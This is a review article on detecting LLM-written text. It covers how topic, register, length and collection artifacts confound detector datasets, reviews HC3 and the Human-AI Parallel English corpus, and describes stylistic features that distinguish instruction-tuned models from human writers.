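# Word choice, register and topic in telling human from LLM-written text

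## What a detector learns from its dataset

A detector is a program or model that decides whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a given passage. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Some detectors need no training and only measure how predictable a passage is to an LLM. For most others, researchers collect texts by people, produce texts with LLMs, and train a classifier to separate the two. The classifier can use any difference between the two collections, and besides authorship, they often differ in subject, source, length and formatting.

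The survey *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) compares a short human-written passage with one by ChatGPT. The human passage comes from a Chalkbeat news story about New York City schools blocking ChatGPT. ChatGPT's passage begins "The sun was setting over the city, casting a warm glow" and describes people hurrying home from work. The survey colours each word by how highly GPT-2, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2019, ranked it among likely next words: green for the top ten, yellow for the rest of the top hundred, red for the rest of the top thousand, and purple for anything lower. *GLTR* (2019) introduced this colouring on the assumption that LLMs mostly choose likely words, and in its own demonstration a GPT-2 sample contained no purple and very little red. Tang and colleagues note a clear difference between their two passages.

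We can't tell from this pair where that difference comes from. The news item mentions a city, officials, a weekday, and a product that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 would rank many of these words low no matter who wrote them. The sunset passage contains no names. If a person had written the sunset passage and ChatGPT the report on the school ban, the colours might well have been the other way round.

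Content words, such as *election*, *chatbot* and *diabetes*, name the subject of a text, while style words, such as *moreover* and *crucial*, could appear in a text on any subject. A dataset has a topic confound when its human and machine texts differ in subject matter, so that a detector can guess the label from the subject without recognising authorship. A shortcut is any cue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a property of machine writing in general.

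The two passages also differ in register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose. Differences in register can make style words misleading evidence too. *Moreover* fits any subject but is far more common in essays than in forum posts, so in a dataset of human forum posts and machine essays it would look like a sign of machine writing for that reason alone.

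Tang and colleagues use their figure to illustrate a tool, and later in the survey they warn that a detector can pick up, and even amplify, accidental patterns from data collection. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether detectors find stable signs of machine authorship or cues particular to a dataset.

### Building the dataset

Researchers mostly take the human half of a dataset from existing text, because paying people to write is slow and expensive. They use Wikipedia articles, scholarly papers, or ready-made collections such as 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *MAGE* (2023), a large collection for testing detectors, draws on ten sources, including Yelp reviews, news articles, Reddit stories and scientific abstracts. These texts reflect the conventions of the platforms they come from, while the machine texts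 usually come straight from a model. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that a detector can then rely on source, genre or formatting to tell the two classes apart.

The simplest classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, counting its words and ignoring their order. ("The school blocked the chatbot" and "the chatbot blocked the school" have the same bag of words.) In training, a common method called logistic regression gives every word a weight, generally positive for words more common in the machine texts and negative for words more common in the human ones. To classify a text, it adds up the weights of the words and labels the text as machine-written if the total is above a cut-off. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report from OpenAI, describes a classifier of this kind that uses single words and word pairs to detect GPT-2 text. It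 was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% accurate on text from the largest.

More recent detectors often start from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which takes word order and context into account, and continue its training on the labelled texts. They usually score higher, but it is harder to see what they rely on. For both kinds of detector, the training procedure contains no information about which differences are due to authorship, so any difference that separates the labels reduces the training error.

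### What the model gets to start from

How closely the human and LLM texts in a dataset match in topic depends mostly on the prompt. At one extreme is free generation, where the model gets no prompt or only a vague one. In 2019 OpenAI released 250,000 documents from WebText, a collection of web pages, alongside 250,000 random samples from each size of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, so the samples probably covered much the same topics as the human pages. But when researchers give a chatbot a vague request, there is no reason to expect its default topics to match those of the human texts they picked.

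The release also shows how much the sampling method can affect detection accuracy. OpenAI's simple classifiers reached accuracies from the mid-70s to the high 80s in percent on samples drawn from GPT-2's full range of next words, and in the mid-90s on samples limited at each step to the 40 most likely words.

Prompting a model with a human document's title narrows the subject it writes about. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains and had eleven LLMs write counterparts from templates such as "Write a recipe for", followed by the title. To stay close to real use, it left the length to the model, and the human texts averaged 378.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) while GPT-3's averaged only 185.6. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) dealt with this difference by putting the original's number of sentences into the prompt. *ARB*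 (2026) gave the model a summary, a story prompt or the opening sentence or two, and prohibited headings and bullet points. Even so, a reporter who covered a school ban has names, dates and quotations that no headline contains, and a model with only the headline has to invent such details or leave them out.

The HC3 corpus of 2023 pairs ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to the same questions, so the two sets cover similar topics.

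For a continuation, the LLM receives the beginning of a human text and continues it. *MAGE* gave 27 LLMs the first 30 words. This method suits base models, which predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. *MAGE* used topic prompts only with OpenAI's models, which could respond to them reliably. The opening gives the model names, tone and register as well as a subject, but 30 words may not be enough for the model to stay consistent with them for several hundred more.

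Human and machine texts match most closely when an LLM rewrites the human ones. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) used ChatGPT to paraphrase 29,395 web texts and linked each paraphrase to its original with an identifier. Each pair should share most of its content words and differ mainly in phrasing. But rewriting also makes the labels doubtful. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which LLMs had revised human texts. Both label every revised document as machine text, although some contain no tokens from the LLM. Dycke and colleagues also recorded 99 people as they wrote, mostly with an LLM available, and kept 362 of the resulting texts. The proportions and patterns of human and machine wording in these texts were quite different from those in the earlier datasets.

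Researchers increasingly combine methods. For each human text, *ARB* has the same LLM write freely on the topic and also rewrite the full original, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of machine text. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) used six kinds of prompt, from a bare title to one with three human examples, and a loop in which the LLM revises its text until it classifies it as human. Human and machine texts that share a question, prompt, opening or subject are called matched texts.

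### Why training settles on the election

To see what matching changes, suppose a dataset holds 1,000 human texts, 60% of which mention an election, and 1,000 machine texts, 5% of which do. The word *moreover* occurs in 10% of the human texts and 40% of the machine texts.

A rule that labels texts mentioning an election as human and all others as machine correctly classifies 600 human texts and 950 machine texts out of 2,000 texts in total, an accuracy of 77.5%. A rule that labels texts containing *moreover* as machine and all others as human correctly classifies 400 machine texts and 900 human texts, an accuracy of 65%. A training procedure that minimizes errors will favour the election rule.

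If the texts are matched so that both sides mention the election 60% of the time, the election rule still classifies 600 human texts correctly, but now only 400 machine texts. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The *moreover* rule stays at 65%.

| Rule | Dataset | Human texts wrongly called machine | Machine texts caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election means human | as collected | 40% | 95% | 77.5% |
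| Election means human | matched | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| *Moreover* means machine | as collected | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| *Moreover* means machine | matched | 10% | 40% | 65% |

The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly called machine-written. On the texts as collected, the more accurate rule has four times the false positive rate of the other. The problem would get worse with a change of source. For example, the election rule would call a whole set of human recipes machine-written, because none of them mentions an election.

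Assuming that the two words occur independently of each other within each half of the dataset, a classifier that uses both gives all four combinations the same label as it would from the election alone. A mention of the election favours a human author by 60 to 5, or 12 to 1, and *moreover* favours a machine by 4 to 1, so a text with both is labelled human, at odds of 3 to 1. For a text with neither, the missing election favours a machine by 95 to 40 and the missing *moreover* favours a human by 90 to 60, so the label is machine, at about 1.6 to 1. Adding the style word changes the classifier's confidence but none of its labels, and accuracy stays at 77.5%. A classifier would come to depend on *moreover* only if it were trained afresh on matched texts.

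The 65% stays the same after matching because the example assumes that *moreover* doesn't depend on subject or register. If people writing about elections used it more often than people writing about football, matching would change its rates too.

### Other shortcuts

Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador (2024), in *TEXTMACHINA*, describe software for generating detection datasets. They define a bias as any artificially introduced pattern in such a dataset that a trained model can exploit as a proxy for the real task, and they list seven:

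- Topic bias: the human reviews are all of hotels, while the machine reviews are of cars, books or electronics.
- Length bias: one side is much longer. Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, found that the human texts in MGTBench, a detection benchmark, were on average more than twice as long as the machine texts.
- Structure bias: legal documents follow a strict layout, which an LLM may fail to reproduce.
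- Disclosure bias: the machine text gives itself away with a phrase such as "As an AI". In *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* the model Llama-3 often began with "Here is the polished version:", and the researchers therefore fed their detector each text from the second sentence on.
- Language bias: the human reviews are in English and a machine review slips into Spanish.
- Encoding bias: the machine side stores certain symbols differently, which happens especially with emoji and with multilingual models.
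- Context bias: this arises with continuations. A person wrote that two coins of €1 make €2; the LLM, given everything up to the sum, returns only "€2". Unless the researchers keep the opening in both texts or cut it from both, the fragment reveals the label.

Cleaning the dataset can remove much of this. Sarvazyan and colleagues' software discards texts in the wrong language, repairs symbols, deletes disclosure phrases and trims the human and LLM texts to similar lengths. But no filter can turn a car review into a hotel review, so topics have to be matched earlier, in the prompts. The software also trains a simple classifier on how often words and characters appear, to check how difficult the dataset is. A high score is a reason to look at which words most influence the classifier.

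Gritsai and colleagues give some idea of how much such cues may help a detector. Competition entries had scored up to 99.9%, but detectors did markedly worse in real use, so the researchers tested several kinds of detector on existing datasets. They measured F1, which balances missed machine texts against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.0. On MGTBench, with its unequal lengths, a classifier trained on that dataset scored 0.961. Binoculars, a method that uses no training texts and so cannot learn a dataset's peculiarities, scored 0.364. On an English dataset from the SemEval competition, Binoculars scored 0.913 and the trained classifier 0.991. Length is not the only possible explanation, because the datasets also differ in the LLMs that wrote the machine texts, but the wide gap on MGTBench is reason to suspect that the trained classifier relied partly on the dataset's peculiarities.

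### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar texts

Most detectors output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but lets more machine texts through. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the false positive rate. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of their human texts, but no threshold brought the rate for ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, below 16.9%. Even at 5%, a detector would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 human-written essays.

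AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. For a yes-or-no cue on equal numbers of human and machine texts, AUROC equals accuracy, which is 0.775 for the election on the texts as collected and 0.65 for *moreover*.

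Tang and colleagues use two imaginary detectors to explain why average accuracy misleads. Detector A recognises 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses on the rest. Detector B is right 50.5% of the time on everything. Their average accuracy is the same, but a teacher could act only on A's certain cases. Researchers now often also report the share of machine texts caught at a very low false positive rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) reports it at false positive rates of 1% and 0.01%. Its test texts come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-Instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B, models several generations old by 2026.

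AUROC can hide another kind of failure, which appears only in out-of-domain tests, where the texts' topic, genre or source was absent from training. *MAGE* trained detectors on nine of its ten sources and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each source in turn. The best detector, which used the pretrained model Longformer, had an AUROC of 0.93, not far below the 0.99 it reached on familiar sources. However, it called 61.95% of the human texts machine-written. Machine texts from the new source still tended to score above human ones, which is all that AUROC measures, but most of the human scores were on the wrong side of the cut-off. Adding 0.1% of the data from the new source to the training largely fixed the problem.

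With the threshold set to give 5% false positives, Dugan and colleagues found that RADAR, an openly available detector, caught 99.2% of ChatGPT's texts in the books category but only 0.4% of its reviews. They infer that detectors do better on domains and models that were in their training data.

Such results show that a detector depended on something in its training domains, but not what it depended on. Moving from book texts to reviews changes the subject, register, source and length at once. Holding out single topics within one genre, as researchers have done with student essays, comes closer to isolating the effect of subject.

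## ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions: the HC3 corpus

The simplest way to match the topics of human and LLM-written texts is to give people and an LLM the same questions. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the earliest large corpora of this kind, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The English part of HC3 has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. The Chinese part has 12,853 questions, with 22,259 human answers and 17,522 ChatGPT answers.

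### Where the answers came from

Guo and colleagues took all the human answers from existing sources. In the English half, 17,112 questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", 3,933 from investment posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 1,248 from a collection of medical dialogues, and 1,187 from WikiQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The other 842 concern computer science concepts from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote these questions themselves ("Please explain what is", followed by the concept) and used Wikipedia's descriptions as the human answers. The Chinese half draws on seven sources, including an online encyclopedia and collections of legal and psychological questions. Although the paper's title refers to human experts, Reddit users not known to be experts wrote 51,336 of the 58,546 English answers.

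ChatGPT was then available only through a website, so the researchers used automation tools to enter the questions there. They started a new conversation each time because earlier exchanges can influence an answer. Repeated answers to the same question differed little, so the researchers kept one for most questions. For certain sources, they added an instruction to bring ChatGPT's answers closer to the human ones, such as "Explain like I'm five" for the Reddit questions.

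### Length, vocabulary and grammar

ChatGPT's English answers averaged 198 words and human answers 143, yet the human answers contained more distinct words. Guo and colleagues also calculated density, the number of distinct words per hundred words of text, as D = 100 × V / (L × N), where V is the number of distinct words, L the average answer length in words and N the number of answers. Density was higher for the human answers in every source, in both languages.

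| Source of the human answers | Average length in words (human / ChatGPT) | Distinct words (human / ChatGPT) | Density (human / ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 134 / 195 | 55,098 / 44,926 | 2.46 / 1.38 |
| WikiQA | 35 / 132 | 9,606 / 16,251 | 23.06 / 10.40 |
| Wikipedia | 229 / 208 | 15,859 / 9,741 | 8.21 / 5.55 |
| Medical dialogues | 93 / 210 | 11,847 / 7,694 | 10.42 / 3.00 |
| Investment posts | 202 / 226 | 25,500 / 21,411 | 3.21 / 2.41 |
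| All English | 143 / 198 | 79,157 / 66,622 | 2.33 / 1.41 |

Density is a poor measure for comparing collections of different sizes. Writers repeat more words as a text grows, so its density falls. On the WikiQA questions, ChatGPT wrote almost four times as much as people did and used far more distinct words, but its density was lower. The Wikipedia part gives a fairer comparison because the lengths are close, and there the human texts had 63% more distinct words. However, it still compares many Wikipedia contributors with a single model.

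ChatGPT's English answers had more nouns, verbs, adjectives, determiners (such as *the*), auxiliary verbs and coordinating conjunctions than the human ones, and fewer adverbs and punctuation marks. Guo and colleagues point out that academic papers and official documents have a similar profile. They also used a parser to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and measured the distance between the two. Links to punctuation marks were much longer in ChatGPT's answers, perhaps because its sentences were longer. Links between words joined by a conjunction were shorter.

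The HC3 researchers compared the sentiment of the answers using a classifier trained on tweets. It labelled most human and ChatGPT answers neutral, but the neutral share was higher for ChatGPT, and it found clearly more negative text in the human answers. The researchers warn that single words such as "but" and "sorry" can mislead the classifier.

They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model gives to each token. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low values, while the human answers had a long tail of high ones.

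The evidence on formality consists of readers' impressions rather than counts. Volunteers each looked through at least 100 sets of answers and described what they noticed. ChatGPT tended to define the central concept, answer step by step and finish with a summary, using connecting phrases such as "In general" and "on the other hand". People changed the subject, joked, used slang such as "LOL" and "TL;DR", and showed feeling with repeated exclamation marks.

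### Removing the indicating words

Guo and colleagues suspected that some phrases would make detection too easy. Their list of "indicating words" for ChatGPT included "AI assistant" and "I'm sorry to hear that", and the list for people included "Hmm", "Nope" and "My view is". They made a filtered copy of the corpus by deleting every sentence that contained a listed phrase, and trained detectors on both versions. They also split the answers into single sentences to see how well the detectors worked on short texts.

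One detector was based on RoBERTa. The other was a logistic regression whose only inputs were the number of words in each of GLTR's four colour bands. The scores below are F1 in percent for English, before and after filtering both the training and the test texts.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | full answers | full answers | 99.82 | 99.79 |
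| RoBERTa | full answers | sentences | 81.89 | 86.60 |
| RoBERTa | sentences | sentences | 98.43 | 98.43 |
| GLTR bands | full answers | full answers | 98.26 | 98.30 |
| GLTR bands | full answers | sentences | 71.58 | 69.48 |
| GLTR bands | sentences | sentences | 88.18 | 88.35 |

The filter made almost no difference on full English answers. In Chinese, it lowered the GLTR detector's score from 89.61 to 86.51 and RoBERTa's from 98.79 to 98.14. The largest change in English came when RoBERTa was trained on full answers and tested on single sentences. Its score rose by almost five points, and by a similar amount, from 81.89 to 87.17, when the test sentences were left unfiltered.

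A likely reason is that a long answer often contains at least one giveaway phrase, so a detector trained on long answers can do well by looking for those phrases, but most single sentences have none. Once the phrases are removed, the detector has to learn cues that occur throughout the answers. Matching had the same effect in the election example, where *moreover* became useful only after the stronger cue had lost its value.

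The near-perfect scores on filtered answers show that plenty of other cues remained, but some of these had nothing to do with writing. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, noticed that the human texts in the English half often had a stray space before punctuation marks, while ChatGPT's did not. RoBERTa uses a different token for a full stop when a space comes before it. A rule that labelled a sentence human whenever it contained this token reached an F1 of 82.12% on HC3's test sentences, slightly above the 81.89% of the RoBERTa detector trained on full answers. The RoBERTa detector trained on sentences scored far higher, but it could have used the spaces too. Deleting sentences that contain "Hmm" doesn't remove the stray spaces from the rest, so they may also have raised the filtered scores.

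Other researchers have found the same problem. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) uses HC3 but leaves out all the Reddit and WikiQA questions, three quarters of the English half, because web-crawling errors made the human texts trivial to identify. The problem also occurs outside HC3. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) covers ten sets of scientific documents from six detection benchmarks. In the sets taken from the preprint server arXiv, the strongest cue was again whitespace left over from collecting the human documents.

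### Same question, different register

Cleaning up the spaces would still leave a difference that comes from the corpus's design. Tian and colleagues quote the first pair in HC3's sentence test. The person writes, "You can't just go around assassinating the leaders of countries you don't like!" ChatGPT's sentence begins, "It is generally not acceptable or ethical to advocate for or condone". Both sentences disapprove of assassination, but they differ in register. The person uses a contraction, an exclamation mark and "you", while ChatGPT's sentence is impersonal and qualified. A person could easily write the second sentence in an essay, and ChatGPT could produce something like the first if a user asked for a blunt forum reply.

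Answers to the same question share a topic, but they can still differ in writer, audience and setting. The Reddit users were chatting with strangers on a forum, while ChatGPT answered in its default voice, that of a polite assistant. Adding "Explain like I'm five" to the question asks for a simple answer but not for the tone of a forum.

The gap between ChatGPT and human answers in HC3 depends heavily on the source of the human answers. Across the five English sources, ChatGPT's average length varied from 132 to 226 words, while the human average varied from 35 to 229. ChatGPT's answers were therefore much longer on average than WikiQA's and slightly shorter than Wikipedia's. In Chinese, too, the human answers were longer than ChatGPT's in the encyclopedia and psychology parts. The gap in density also varied, with the human figure 1.3 times ChatGPT's for investment posts and 3.5 times for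 medical dialogues.

How easy it is to tell the two apart varies in the same way. Guo and colleagues showed single answers to eight volunteers who used ChatGPT often. These volunteers recognised 97% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions, 94% for Reddit, 78% for WikiQA, 73% for investment and 61% for Wikipedia. Nine volunteers who had never heard of ChatGPT recognised 48% overall. Wikipedia was also the hardest English source for the RoBERTa detector, which had an F1 of 96.37% on ChatGPT's full answers there and 100% on Reddit. Among the seven Chinese sources, the encyclopedia had the lowest recognition rate, 64%. Encyclopedia entries are formal and impersonal, much like ChatGPT's default style, so this pattern would be expected if people and the detector rely heavily on register.

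These samples are small, about 30 questions per source with two to five volunteers each, but the results are less likely to be due to chance because they agree across two languages and between volunteers and a detector. Register does not fully explain them, however. When the frequent users saw a Wikipedia text and ChatGPT's answer side by side, they picked out ChatGPT's 97% of the time.

HC3's overall averages hide this variation because 70% of the English questions come from Reddit. The English half therefore mostly compares Reddit posts with an assistant's answers. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) still uses the corpus with this imbalance, and 16,153 of the 23,363 questions left after removing duplicates are from Reddit. Guo and colleagues list the imbalance as a limitation and acknowledge that their conclusions might not hold if a prompt asked ChatGPT to pretend to be Shakespeare.

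HC3 Plus extends the corpus with summaries, translations and paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), these are much harder to detect than the original answers, because the model keeps the content of the human source and the stylistic differences disappear. In these tasks the source text supplies the subject and much of the register.

The other result suggests that asking for the right register still leaves a large gap between model and human text. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, gave seven open models prompts that described the situation, for example that the writer was taking part in an online creative writing forum. They compared the output with human texts in five registers, using 67 grammatical and lexical features from the linguist Douglas Biber. In every register, every model was much further from the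 human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. The gap was far larger for spoken conversation than for how-to articles. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Differences that remain with such prompts are better evidence about machine writing than the raw gaps in HC3, where nobody asked ChatGPT to sound like a forum user.

### What held for newer models

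The finding of a formal, noun-heavy style has held up best in later studies. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies, including HC3, and found repeated reports of more nouns, determiners and prepositions and fewer adverbs in machine text. This agreement is weaker than it looks because 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. But Nieth and colleagues found longer words in text from all seven models they tested and, with few exceptions, more nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as *announcement*). Terčon and Dobrovoljc conclude that machine text has fewer adjectives, while HC3 and nearly all of Nieth and colleagues' comparisons show more. Studies also disagree on whether LLMs write longer or shorter sentences than people.

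The finding on answer length depends partly on the model. *Whose LLM is it Anyway?* (2024) reports answers to HC3 questions from GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4's answers were shorter than GPT-3.5's in four of the five English sources. Bard's answers to the Reddit questions averaged 134 words, the same as the human Reddit answers in HC3.

The finding of neutral sentiment is the least secure. The same researchers also scored GPT-3.5's answers from HC3 and classed 53.8% as positive and only 3% as neutral, whereas Guo and colleagues had found neutral to be the largest class. Both studies used answers from the same corpus, so the disagreement probably comes from how they scored sentiment. Sentiment also differs between models. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences from -1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). GPT-4o averaged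 0.260 and the human texts 0.135, while Google's Gemma (0.146) and Meta's Llama (0.160) were close to the human average.

Low perplexity may no longer be typical of the strongest models. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that all nine recent models they studied, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, used more rare word sequences than human writing did. The human texts were film subtitles, StackExchange posts and student essays, which only roughly match the models' chats, coding sessions and essays. They therefore also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps the content but replaces the wording, and the rare sequences became less frequent. Machine translation favours common phrasing and would probably do this to any text, but the effect was small or absent for the older Llama models, so the newer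 ones seem to choose unusual wording. The study counted word pairs missing from a reference corpus and used a simple three-word model, whereas perplexity for HC3 was measured with GPT-2. Still, a detector that expects machine text to be predictable could misjudge text from such models.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) tested models in simulated medical consultations. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than people speaking as patients, the reverse of the HC3 result. But all of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still used too few interjections like HC3's "Hmm".

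## Continuing human texts: grammar and register in the Human-AI Parallel English corpus

In HC3, humans and ChatGPT answered the same questions but in different situations. A model gets much closer to the human writer's situation if it starts from the writer's own text. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words of a human text, asked for the next 500, and compared the results with what the human wrote next. Their study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Its main collection of texts is the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E).

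### How the corpus works

The researchers collected 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic articles, online news, out-of-copyright fiction, podcast transcripts, blog posts, and film and television scripts. They took roughly the first 1,000 words of each and split them at a sentence boundary into two chunks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used each Llama model both in its base form and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. They gave the instruction-tuned models the first chunk and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They gave the base models only the chunk.

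Giving people and models the same question matches their texts on subject but little else, and the 30-word openings in *MAGE* show little of the register. A 500-word opening from a podcast in which two friends discuss a match would include their names, slang and unfinished sentences, and the model's continuation would be compared with the next few minutes of the same conversation.

The two human chunks also show how much a text varies under the same author. People used 37.5 past-tense verbs per 1,000 words in the first chunks and 41.9 in the second, a rise of 12%, so a gap of that size between a model and a person would mean little.

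Even with this design, the human and model continuations differ in names and facts, because the author knows how the article or story continues and the model has to invent it. This should affect grammar less than vocabulary. The researchers kept a text only if all six models returned a usable continuation of at least 100 words, which left 8,290 of the 12,000. According to Carnegie Mellon University's description of the data, *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, the models sometimes refused to continue violent or sexually explicit texts. The human texts in HAP-E are therefore probably milder than the sources they came from.

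### Participles, nominalizations and tapestries

Brown and Reinhart (2024) describe *pseudobibeR*, the program that counts the Biber features, 66 of which the study used. It searches for patterns and listed words in texts where a parser has labelled each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Brown and Reinhart warn that some counts are approximate and that irregular spelling or punctuation makes them unreliable.

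The table lists eight of the features, and italics mark the feature in each example. The model columns show rates as a percentage of the human rate in the second chunks.

| Feature | Example | Human uses per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Llama 3 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Citing privacy*, the school blocked the chatbot. | 1.7 | 527% | 261% | 102% |
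| Relative clause with *that* as its subject | the rule *that annoyed everyone* | 2.1 | 263% | 173% | 68% |
| Nominalization | the *announcement* of the ban | 14.6 | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Phrasal co-ordination | *parents and teachers* | 6.1 | 194% | 170% | 97% |
| Attributive adjective | a *strict* rule | 43.8 | 150% | 104% | 83% |
| Clausal co-ordination | The ban began, *and* students complained. | 12.4 | 59% | 127% | 116% |
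| Agentless passive | The chatbot *was blocked*. | 7.8 | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| *Because* | They left *because* it rained. | 1.5 | 20% | 38% | 105% |

Human texts average just under one present participial clause per 500 words, while GPT-4o's continuations average four or five. One GPT-4o sentence contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also uses about 16 nominalizations per 500 words, compared with about 7 in human texts. Reinhart and colleagues describe this style as informationally dense and noun-heavy, and it appeared even though the openings included film scripts and podcasts.

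GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned Llama models differed from people in opposite directions on some features, including downtoners such as *barely*. GPT-4o joined clauses with *and* much less often than people did, while the Llama models did so more often. GPT-4o used 60% as many contractions as people, and Llama 3 70B Instruct used 139%. Passives are a poor sign of machine writing here, since all four instruction-tuned models used fewer agentless passives than people did. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke et al., 2026) nevertheless cites this study for the claim that LLMs use more passives.

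Some differences in vocabulary are much larger than those in grammar. Among words that people used more than once per million words, GPT-4o used *camaraderie* at 162 times the human rate, *tapestry* at 155 times and *intricate* at 119 times. It used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people. But ratios above 100 usually occur only for words that people hardly ever use. If people wrote *tapestry* just over once per million words, GPT-4o wrote it about once in 6,500 words, or once in every twelve continuations. GPT-4o's participial clauses, at 5.3 times the human rate, are a more useful cue for judging a single passage because most passages contain them.

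A few entries in the word lists are artifacts of the procedure. Llama's instruction-tuned models overused *continuation* because their replies sometimes began by announcing that a continuation would follow, which is the disclosure bias that Sarvazyan and colleagues warn about. The base version of Llama 3 8B used *Deborah* at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

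### Telling seven sources apart

Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest on three quarters of HAP-E and tested it on the rest. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the rate of nominalizations is above some value. Using only the Biber rates, the random forest classified each passage as written by a person or by a specific one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

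Most of the errors were confusions between two sizes of the same model. The forest misclassified 4.2% of machine texts as human, and its false positive rate was 9.8%. When it only had to distinguish human texts from those of a single model, its accuracy was typically between 93% and 98%. Accuracy remained high when the researchers trained on HAP-E and tested on a second corpus of 9,615 texts, built the same way from the Corpus of Contemporary American English; it was 98.4% for GPT-4o. A peculiarity in how they collected one corpus, such as scanning errors in the scripts, is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

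However, both corpora use the same models and task. The researchers also tested the forests on arXiv abstracts, half real and half written by GPT-3.5 from the paper's title alone. The forest trained on GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 70.6%, the one trained on Llama 3 70B Instruct from 95.3% to 68.2%, and those trained on the base models to between 51% and 52%.

The abstracts differ from HAP-E in model, register and prompt, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop. Length may also have contributed, because rates from short texts are noisy. A single participial clause in a 150-word abstract gives a rate of 6.7 per 1,000 words, four times the human average. The forests trained on instruction-tuned models stayed above chance, which suggests that these models share some features with GPT-3.5.

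### What instruction tuning does

The Llama 3 results are the best evidence that the style comes from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. The base and instruction-tuned versions share an architecture and pretraining data, but the base versions used present participial clauses at 94% and 102% of the human rate, and the tuned versions at 224% and 261%. Nominalizations, phrasal co-ordination and vocabulary show the same split. Model size made much less difference, with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions close to each other on most features.

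Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces the style, either because the people who rate answers prefer it or as a side effect of other goals. But only the tuned models received an instruction, so part of the gap between them and the base models could come from the prompt. The comparison also does not separate the stages of tuning, which usually include learning from example answers and learning from ratings. The researchers had no base version of GPT-4o to compare.

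Classifiers can also tell base models' texts from human ones. A logistic regression did so only about 75% of the time, but the random forest, which can use combinations of features, reached 93% to 94%. For example, a base model might use contractions and nominalizations each at the human rate but mix them in one passage, while people tend to use them in different kinds of text.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, repeated the experiment with 16 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They split texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English, after 500 words and used the rest of each text for comparison. They used Biber's dimensions, which group features whose frequencies rise and fall together, instead of single features. For instance, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common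 in stories and rare in contracts, so they count toward a narrative dimension. Biber identified six dimensions in English.

To score a model on dimension *d*, Milička and colleagues took the average difference between the human continuations and the model's, and divided it by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts:

b_d = mean(human second half − model) / SE(human second half − human first half)

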